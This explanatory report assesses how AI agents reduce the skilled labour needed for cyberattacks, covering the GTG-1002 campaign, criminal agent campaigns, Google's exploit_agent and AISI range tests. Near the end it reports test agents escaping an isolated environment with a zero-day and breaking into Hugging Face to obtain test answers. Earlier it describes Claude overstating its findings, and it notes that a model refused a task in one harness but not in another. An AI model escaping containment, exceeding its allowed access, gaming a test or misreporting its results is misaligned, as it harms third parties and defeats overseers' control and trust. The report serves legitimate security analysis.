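GTG-1002 also needed people outside the attacks themselves to build and maintain the software. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to additional teams once an intrusion had achieved its aims. The size of those teams is unknown, so the total reduction in staff is also unknown.

By Klein's estimate, Claude replaced ten people, the size of an OC3 team on RAND's scale, rather than the 100 people of an OC4 operation. A small group could have assembled a team of ten if it could find enough experienced hackers. The campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can save skilled labor, but weak evidence that they can substitute for the large staffs that only states employ.

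### Invented results and the need to check them

Claude frequently overstated what it had found. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person reviewed Claude's output or sent it back for more work. Klein said, for example, that a person had to review a list of a target's systems before Claude could start testing them for flaws.

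Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A simple program can detect a false password by trying it, but recognizing that a supposedly secret document is already public requires some knowledge of the subject. Checking therefore reduces the labor savings most in work that needs judgment, where an inexperienced group would also be weakest. More reliable models would require less checking.

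Most of the attacks failed. According to a commentary in SC Media, the success rate was roughly 10 to 17 percent, which could reflect either good defenses or the limits of the AI. Anthropic's bans may also have stopped some attacks that would have succeeded later. The campaign shows that a few operators could attack many targets at once, but not whether Claude made any single attack more likely to work, because nobody knows how many of the same 30 targets a human team would have breached.

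### Criticism of Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers complained most that the report lacked indicators of compromise. These are traces of an attack, such as internet addresses and files, that other organizations can look for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". A BleepingComputer article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, quoted another researcher, Daniel Card, calling it "marketing guff". BleepingComputer had asked for technical information about the attacks and received no answer.

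Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. For those organizations, at least, this answers the complaint that Anthropic left defenders without help. Even publishing the indicators would not let outsiders verify the 80 to 90 percent figure, because indicators of compromise show that an attacker was in a network but not whether a person or an AI chose each step. Easterly asked for more relevant evidence, including prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to intervene.

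Anthropic originally reported in its summary that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A person typing commands couldn't work that fast, but an ordinary script easily could, so speed alone is poor evidence that Claude was making decisions. Its ability to adapt to unfamiliar systems is better evidence, and *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes this in more detail than the original report.

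Beaumont's other criticism was that the hackers used common techniques that security products could already detect. Anthropic agrees that they relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, but concludes from this that similar attacks could spread quickly. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks were "trivial" and that the worrying part was how much of the coordination the AI did itself.

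Anthropic and Wilkes have the better argument about labor. Anyone could download these tools before 2025, so the shortage was of skilled labor to run them, and Claude supplied much of that labor. But Beaumont's point limits what the case shows about elite hacking, because the campaign did not depend on advanced exploits or custom malware, which are among the hardest things for a unit's staff to produce.

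### The attribution to China

Klein told CyberScoop that GTG-1002's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein had further evidence that he could not disclose. When the report came out, SC Media noted that Anthropic had not published how it attributed the campaign and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed its conclusion. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogs hacking techniques, lists a likely connection to China, but its entry relies on Anthropic's account.

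Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model, where they were likely to be detected, when they could use private ones. She suggested to CyberScoop that they wanted to be noticed, to send a message to Washington. Another possibility is that Claude was better at the work than the alternatives.

*Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (SC Media, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that belonged to a different Chinese espionage campaign. The servers held stolen source code and the operators' own logs, which showed that they had used Claude Code alongside a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This supports the general claim that Chinese spies use American agents and makes GTG-1002's choice of one look less odd, but it cannot confirm who GTG-1002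 was or how much of the work Claude did.

### A saving for a capable attacker

If Anthropic's attribution is correct, the campaign directly supports the cost claim. Chinese state units such as Unit 61398 were stealing data from foreign companies long before AI agents existed, and GTG-1002 went after similar victims with common tools. Claude let the group attack more of them at once, but a Chinese state unit with enough people could have done everything in Anthropic's account. The doubts about attribution matter because the same campaign would be strong evidence for the feasibility claim if the hackers were a few private individuals without state support.

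*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern in AI-enabled hacking generally. It cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups will gain the most, because they know enough to check an AI's output but have lacked the resources to work at scale. States already had those resources, and novices often cannot recognize the AI's mistakes.

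### Whether weaker groups could follow

This case alone is not enough to support Anthropic's forecast that weaker groups could mount similar attacks. Such a group would have to obtain the software that coordinated Claude, check Claude's results and find a use for the stolen data.

The software demanded more human skill than any other part of the 2025 campaign. It was the largest obstacle, but also the easiest to remove, because once one skilled team has written such a program, others can copy it for almost nothing. Within a year, public hacking frameworks reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The company also reports that every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the same way of working.

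The evidence about checking is less clear. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used only about 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. It stood out for how it used an agent to link those techniques into a whole attack. Across all the accounts, the attackers' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score.

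Guru and colleagues conclude that the ability to coordinate agents now matters more than technical skill. But the score combines an attacker's apparent intent, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so it does not measure whether attacks succeeded. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used the model to move between systems inside a victim's network, as GTG-1002 did. A weak correlation in these data does not show that a novice could have run the 2025 campaign.

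A weaker group would not need to copy the whole operation, however. GTG-1002 apparently had other teams to make long-term use of its access, which matters for espionage. A criminal can sell stolen data or demand a ransom for it and move on, so he may not need the labor that Claude did not replace.

By September 2026 Anthropic made the stronger claim that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state operations and individuals, based on later cases that included campaigns by single operators. It also acknowledged that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and that several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reports that security experts largely welcomed this later account, which included indicators of compromise. But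 Anthropic picked its most notable cases and gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. It is hard to judge how much agents help a typical weak group without knowing how many such groups tried the same methods and failed.

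## Criminal hacking campaigns of 2026 run by AI agents

In October 2026 a security researcher found records of a criminal hacking campaign's successes and failures. Since September 25, AI agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had succeeded at over 100 companies. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026), written for the security company NorForge, describes the records without naming the victims. A Reuters investigation of the same activity, which Claims Journal published as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), names them.

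### The campaign against 1,200 websites

The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates several AI agents working on one problem. The user gives it a target and a goal. The agents work toward the goal and post each discovery on a shared board, where all the other agents can read it. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to. Cairn therefore does part of a team leader's job by dividing up the work and passing on results. Its developer has written on X that it was not designed for hacking.

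Cairn's control panels are ordinary web pages, and some hackers had left theirs open to anyone who found them. Fagerland identified more than 20 that probably belonged to attackers, all apparently motivated by money. Fourteen seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation with over 1,100 attack projects. Its targets were mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia.

The operation gave its agents short instructions, describing its preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and used software to send them tasks automatically. In a typical task, it told the agents that the listed shops had traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million and that a program had already checked that customers could place orders. These criteria select shops that are worth robbing, whether or not they have known weaknesses.

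Fagerland told Reuters that the agents, which appeared to use both Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, had used roughly $5,000 worth of AI. About 100 of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, or 8 percent, at a cost of about $4 per attempt and $50 per break-in. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar cost of around $5 per project. These figures exclude servers and the operator's time.

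### What the break-ins achieved

Reuters could not establish whether the hackers had stolen data, or how much. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that they had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said they had reached a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a website that an outside vendor ran for it. At these large companies, the agents seem to have entered websites outside the main corporate networks.

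Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, but the other victims did not reply. The total of about 100 therefore seems to come largely from the agents' own records, and agents can exaggerate, as Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Fagerland thinks the operation was meant to gain lasting access to shops and payment systems so that it could make money from them later. If the average break-in eventually earned more than $50, it would cover the cost of the AI. But somebody would still have to turn the access into money, by selling it or stealing card details, and it is not known whether the operation had done so.

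Other criminals did more certain harm with fewer break-ins, so the number of break-ins is a poor measure of harm. One of the other Cairn users stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to make agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2026 the Israeli company Gambit Security documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies, a quarter as many as the Chinese-speaking operation's campaign, and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

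### An estimate of the labor replaced

The agents typically took about 23 hours to break into a site. Nobody has measured how long people would have taken, so any estimate rests on assumptions.

A high estimate assumes that a skilled person would work no faster than the agents and would spend as long on a failure as on a success. The 1,200 attempts would then take 27,600 hours. The campaign had been running for about three weeks when Reuters reported on it. A person working 40 hours a week would work 120 hours in that time, so matching the agents would have required 230 people.

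If people used ordinary scanning tools to rule out unpromising sites quickly, they might spend half an hour on each of 1,100 failures and an eight-hour day on each of 100 successes. This low estimate comes to 1,350 hours.

| Estimate | Hours of human work | People needed to finish in three weeks | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,350 | 11 | 8 months |
| High | 27,600 | 230 | 13 years |

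If the low estimate is right, one skilled criminal could have carried out the whole campaign in eight months and the agents only made it faster, which would support the cost claim. If the high estimate is right, no individual could have done it, because most of the shops would have changed their software long before the hacker reached them.

The low estimate probably leaves out some of the agents' most valuable work. Fagerland described an attack in which the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They searched for related systems, found a control panel and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had exploited a subtle flaw in it. Fagerland, who has almost three decades of experience in security, said this was not the work of a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools. A person who gave each site half an hour, as the low estimate assumes,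 would have moved on long before finding that flaw, so people working at that pace would have broken into fewer than 100 companies.

The labor saved also depends on how many people ran the campaign. Reuters refers to one hacker, whereas Fagerland's report refers to a group and a "cluster", a set of panels that share language, targets and instructions. These similarities can't show how many people used the panels. One person working full time for the three weeks would have contributed 120 hours, not counting any earlier preparation. Ten people would have contributed 1,200 hours, almost as much as the low estimate of the labor that the agents replaced.

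### Google's report of attacks with no person in the loop

In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that agent-driven attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a system that automated a job normally done by an exploit developer, which is to compare a program's code before and after a fix, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

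Google's researchers found an AI agent they call exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the agent compares versions of popular web applications, looks for the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. It could use several AI models, including some that ran locally. The server also held data stolen from victims. Comments in the code were in Russian, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026) reports in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that Google did not disclose how many organizations the agent had breached.

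News reports disagree about how much of the attack was automatic. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that no person took part at any stage, but the Google statement it quotes covers only finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports that Google rated the threat at Stage 5, at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Google's narrower description is therefore more likely to be right. No person had to act between the fix and the attack, but people set up the system and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data.

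eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that, as of September, Google had not yet observed a fully autonomous attack. The agents it had observed were working under human direction.

A system like exploit_agent saves skilled labor, but its speed may matter more. Suppose half of all websites install a fix within three days. An exploit ready after three hours can reach nearly all the vulnerable sites, while one that takes a developer a week can reach fewer than half. Hiring more developers would help only if they could divide the work on a single flaw, or if there were too many fixes for the existing staff to examine. Agents can also watch for new fixes day and night, which would otherwise require several people working in shifts.

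### Noise and unreliable exploits

This speed makes the attacks easier to detect. Google's researchers wrote that the new attack programs "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that help defenders catch them. Experienced human operators are therefore still valuable to a spy who wants to stay in a network for years, though a thief who needs only an hour inside a website may not care about being detected. Google expects the programs to become stealthier as the underlying models improve.

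Many AI-written exploits also fail. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them. An automated system can find out which exploits work by trying them on real targets. The failures cost it little money, but each one gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

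Google also counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. That count does not show how many of the flaws were found by AI. exploit_agent did not need zero-days, since it attacked flaws for which software makers had already released fixes. Matthews quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, as saying that most attackers were still going after "known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale, rather than using new methods.

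The AI programs that help lone criminals also help established hacking units. Google saw attackers use Cairn against an American aerospace organization and another open-source program, PentAGI, to scan organizations across Asia. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using a program called ARTEX since at least August against financial, government, healthcare, energy and other organizations. Markovic reports that the users of such programs include criminals and suspected Chinese spies, and that one group linked to China was building its own.

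### A credential theft in under six hours

ITPro's *'We can assume that all threat actors are using AI'* describes an earlier case from Google's research. The attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud computing resource and then to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials, all in less than six hours. *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI* (Mitchell, 2026) suggests that the case dates from the second quarter of 2026.

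The six hours are elapsed time, not labor. If one person supervised the agents throughout, the theft took at most six hours of human work, and if three people did, at most 18. Without an estimate of how long the same theft would take by hand, neither figure is enough to work out how many people the agents replaced.

The short time matters more to the victims, because a security team that reviews alerts once a day might not learn of such an attack until it was over. A larger human team might not have been able to match this speed, because some of the steps had to be done in order. The attackers had to plan a tool for stealing credentials before they could build it, and build it before they could use it.

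### Switzerland's first confirmed cases

In late November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that three of the attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure. Two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption. The attackers are unknown, and the agency did not name the victims.

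The success rate of four in five in the Swiss cases is not comparable to the 8 percent in the campaign against online shops. Cairn's records include failed attacks, whereas the Swiss agency knows only about cases that somebody noticed and reported. If agents had broken into four of 50 Swiss organizations they attacked, their success rate would also have been 8 percent. But if the agency had received reports of those four break-ins and only one failed attempt, it would have counted four successes in five cases.

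The Swiss NCSC's first notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, said that every attack known by November 24 had succeeded. Two days later, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, said that four out of five had. The agency did not explain the change, but it may have received a report of a failed attack in between. The notice also said that the attackers acted "with the assistance of an AI agent", so people may have done much of the work.

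The breaches of infrastructure operators may be more serious than a breach of an online shop, but the notice refers to the victims' IT systems. At an electricity company, that could mean office computers rather than the equipment that controls the power supply. Reaching that equipment may take further work, as it did at Natanz.

Schütz said that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw (Constantin, 2026, *Swiss cyber chief*), and the agency wants organizations to install critical fixes within 24 hours. In guidance quoted by The Hacker News, Britain's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. It found that these attacks also relied on familiar mistakes, such as default passwords and login details left in published code, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a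 few hours.

### How much skill the operators needed

The best evidence about an unskilled attacker comes from over 1,000 agent sessions that the security researchers OALABS recovered from a server one attacker had used. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to work out the rest. Claude researched the victims' systems, identified possible flaws and wrote code to exploit them. If the attacker could not have done this without AI, the 14 breaches support the feasibility claim, at least for companies with weak defenses.

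An attacker's skill still affects the results. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, examined how attackers use AI to write malware, expand criminal operations and look for flaws. In each area it found wide differences in sophistication, which it attributed to how much the attackers already knew. This is compatible with the OALABS case, because agents can make a novice effective and still help an expert more.

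The Cairn records probably overrepresent careless operators, since Fagerland could see only the panels that users had failed to protect. One panel exposed an attacker's password-protected store of stolen data and gave full access to it. Fagerland found no obvious state activity on the exposed panels but noted that state hackers would presumably know how to secure theirs. The records show that people with poor security habits can run large campaigns, but they show little about what the best operators can do with the same program.

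### A team's work or easy break-ins in bulk

The security vendor ThreatDown believes that the number of skilled people available for an operation limits attackers' growth. It quotes Anthropic's conclusion from an August 2025 extortion case that a single operator with AI "can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team". The 2026 cases support the idea that one operator with AI can carry out as many attacks as a team, but offer much less evidence that those attacks can be as difficult.

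| Case | Difficulty of targets | Known harm | Operator's skill | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 websites | mostly online shops; at least one hard break-in | about 100 companies breached; data theft not established | unclear; short instructions but an automated supply of tasks | agents replaced an estimated 1,350 to 27,600; operator's own hours unknown |
| exploit_agent | websites without the latest fixes | stolen data found; number of victims not disclosed | enough to set up a system of several agents | none between fix and attack; hours of preparation unknown |
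| Six-hour credential theft | a cloud resource, then many accounts | mass theft of credentials; number unknown | unknown | at most six for each person involved |
| Swiss attacks | small and medium-sized companies and infrastructure operators | four organizations breached; no major disruption | unknown | unknown |
| OALABS case | 14 companies; defenses unknown | 14 companies breached | low | unknown |

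The campaign against online shops was mostly bulk work. Its operator did not need to enter any particular shop, so an 8 percent success rate is very useful. If the chances are independent, a criminal who attacks 50 similar shops for about $200 has a 98 percent chance of getting into at least one. Somebody who needs to enter one particular shop has an 8 percent chance. Trying that shop 50 times would not raise the chance to 98 percent, because an agent that finds no usable flaw the first time will often find none the next.

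Smeets's comparison with stealing handbags from cars applies here. Agents have made it much easier to check every car on the street and can apparently open some of the better locks. None of these cases required the equivalent of stealing a bag from a chosen car at a chosen time. The attackers did not have to stay hidden for years, build a replica of the target or recruit an insider.

Some of the break-ins were harder than "easy" suggests, however. Most hackers would not spend 23 hours on an ordinary online shop, so a shop with a flaw that took that long to find was fairly safe. The price of skilled labor had protected it, rather than good security. At $4 an attempt, that protection is gone, even if the attacker is no better at hacking than before.

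## How AI agents perform on the work of expert hacking teams

In 2026, criminals using AI agents mostly attacked easy targets, so their campaigns are poor evidence of what agents can do against difficult ones. Tests are better evidence because researchers choose the target and can compare agents with human experts. The most demanding public tests include two simulated networks from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced AI models, and a university study that compared an agent system, ARTEMIS, with professional security testers.

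| Test | Target | Expert time | Best result | Cost | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | simulated network of about 20 computers, with a planted route | about 20 hours, estimated | 3 of 10 attempts | up to 100 million tokens per attempt | none |
| Zero Energy (November 2026) | hardened simulated network, no planted route | no published estimate | 12 of 12 attempts | $168 per success (median) | automated protection only |
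| ARTEMIS (2025) | real university network of about 8,000 computers | 10 hours per tester | beat 9 of 10 professionals | $59 an hour | aware of the test and stood aside |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones imitates a small company with weak security. An attacker who already has access to the network must complete 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. It was the first model to take over the whole network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

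Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. At the price per token in AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, though Mythos Preview may have cost more. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost about $770, compared with $1,200 for twenty hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour. The saving is small for anyone who can hire a professional, but the agent is much more important to a group that can't find one.

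The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

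A month later Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The article also reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend.

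### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy to be much harder than the earlier ranges. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weak route, so the models had to find their own.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the cyber range in every attempt between November 10 and 13, 2026. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours given in the headline and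 cost about $50.

The models' methods are more informative than their speed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behavior in its ranges. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign had relied on common tools, so that campaign did not show whether agents could replace a unit's researchers and tool developers. The Zero Energy results suggest that agents can replace some of these specialists.

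A configuration mistake also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test models separately with and without this head start. AISI had also switched off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation.

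Zero Energy ran software that automatically blocks suspicious activity, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 notes that this gives an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI had also disabled OpenAI's safeguards, so a criminal using the public version of the model would get less help.

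AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents the results as a rapid advance since April, and the evidence supports this. The results are weaker evidence of how reliable the models would be elsewhere. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, and that figure applies only to this network. If an operation needed ten such successes in a row and allowed no retries, a 78 percent rate would give it an 8 percent chance of succeeding.

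Some news coverage compared the model's five hours with AISI's five months of work on the range. Thesis9 points out that AISI spent those months building the network that the model attacked. Without a comparable time for human attackers, the test can't show how many people the model replaced.

### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, and gave the same task to ARTEMIS, a system of AI agents. In ARTEMIS, a supervising agent assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate part checks their findings. The researchers scored each flaw by combining how hard it was to find and exploit with how much damage it could do.

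The best professional scored 111.4 points, the AI agent ARTEMIS 95.2 and the next professional 90.0. That version of ARTEMIS cost $59 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, so in 2025 an agent as good as a strong professional cost about the same. The abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS, but the $18 version beat only half of the professionals.

ARTEMIS could investigate several leads at once, whereas one professional noticed a vulnerable server and never returned to it. But the agents reported more nonexistent flaws than the professionals did, and they struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS missed for this reason. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found all of them, so its main difficulty was noticing where to look.

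The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, although none found more than 13. Most of the flaws were each found by only one or two people, so a team of ten found many more than its best member. Ten copies of one agent might not have the same advantage if they all tend to look in the same places, but the study did not test this.

The university's technical staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. The professionals had only ten hours, while such jobs typically last one or two weeks. Lin and colleagues caution that their sample was too small for reliable statistical comparisons. The study is also old for this field, since its agents ran on models from 2025. The study is most useful for showing where agents and people differ.

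### The importance of the surrounding software

The same model can perform differently depending on the software that runs it. In the ARTEMIS study, GPT-5 beat half the professionals when ARTEMIS coordinated it, but only two when it ran in OpenAI's own programming agent. Claude Code refused the task, but the same underlying model did not refuse when it ran in ARTEMIS.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live test network. Its scoring is unusually trustworthy because it uses network records rather than the models' own claims, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*. Only Claude Mythos completed the attack. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a cheap piece of software for running the models then closed the gap between Mythos and the others.

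Such software is easy to copy, so a small group that can't get the best model may be able to make up part of the difference with a better program. Models that anyone can download and run are also not far behind closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that on 70 hacking tasks they matched closed models from four to five months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap was wider on simulated networks.

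### How much expert labor the tests represent

The Last Ones test represents about 20 hours of work for one expert, or half a week. An operation at RAND's fourth level takes 100 person-years, or about 200,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as long. A model that passes the test has done a difficult part of a state unit's work, but only a tiny fraction of the total.

This comparison somewhat understates what agents could do, because the 200,000 hours of a large operation are divided among many people working on shorter tasks in parallel. Agents that are good at each task could work the same way. Someone would still have to decide which tasks matter and fit the results together, and neither AISI's ranges nor ARTEMIS tested agents on that job for more than a few days.

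### Finding flaws in software

People who can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write code to exploit them are among the scarcest staff in a hacking unit. Models have improved at this work faster than at almost any other hacking task. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

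An attacker can do little with a flaw until someone has written an exploit for it, and AI agents have improved even more at writing exploits. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's research, reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

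The summary adds that people who are not security experts can ask the model to look for flaws overnight. This is stronger evidence for the feasibility claim than any result from the simulated networks. A novice who gets a working exploit by morning has something that used to require a rare specialist or a lot of money. But the novice needs access to the model, and must still choose a target, use the exploit and do something with the result.

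By June, Mythos Preview could also turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The criminal system exploit_agent was doing the same job by November.

Later models still fail at the hardest tasks in this specialty. The security company Irregular tests models on finding zero-days in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14 to 17 percent of the challenges in each of the first three groups. GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so a task's rated difficulty is an imperfect guide to whether an AI can do it.

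OpenAI also asked GPT-6 Astra to attack a web browser. Human experts supervised the work and checked the results but could not suggest ideas. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model found several zero-days and after 29 hours combined them into a successful attack. Investigators later discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections ordinary users have. The model could use up to 64 agents at once. If all of them had worked for the full 29 hours, the total would have been 1,856 hours, nearly as many as a full-time employee works in a year.

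### Zero-days in real attacks

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the maker of the affected software about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Attackers would still have needed valid passwords, so it was much less powerful than an exploit that opens a system by itself. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that an AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that it discovered the flaw, although Google had high confidence that AI helped with both.

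Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thought that managing such a large collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. North Korea already had capable hackers, so in this case AI added to the output of existing staff.

Google's count of 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026 is hard to interpret. The 2025 average was eight a month. If exploits appeared independently at that rate, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 30,000 months. The increase is therefore probably not chance, though this is less certain because one group may use several exploits in a single campaign. Defenders may also have become better at noticing exploits, partly by using AI. Even if attackers did use more zero-days, they could have bought them or found them without AI.

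In September, security practitioner Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that there was little evidence of AI-made zero-days becoming normal. Sanabria thought criminals had no reason to create new exploits while flaws several years old still worked. This would explain why an enormous improvement in the supply of flaws has so far had a limited effect on ordinary crime, since most criminals were never held back by a lack of zero-days.

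### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence from a real company is an accident that happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment, but they used a zero-day vulnerability to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might have the answers to the test.

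Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator control of one group of computers and downloaded four private collections of source code. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew who was responsible, described the intrusion as the work of an autonomous agent system from beginning to end.

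Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed, according to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*. A person taking one minute per action would have needed about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. A skilled person would have skipped many of the failed actions, so the agents probably saved less labor than that. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to hacking tests, and there was no sign that they had altered any public models.

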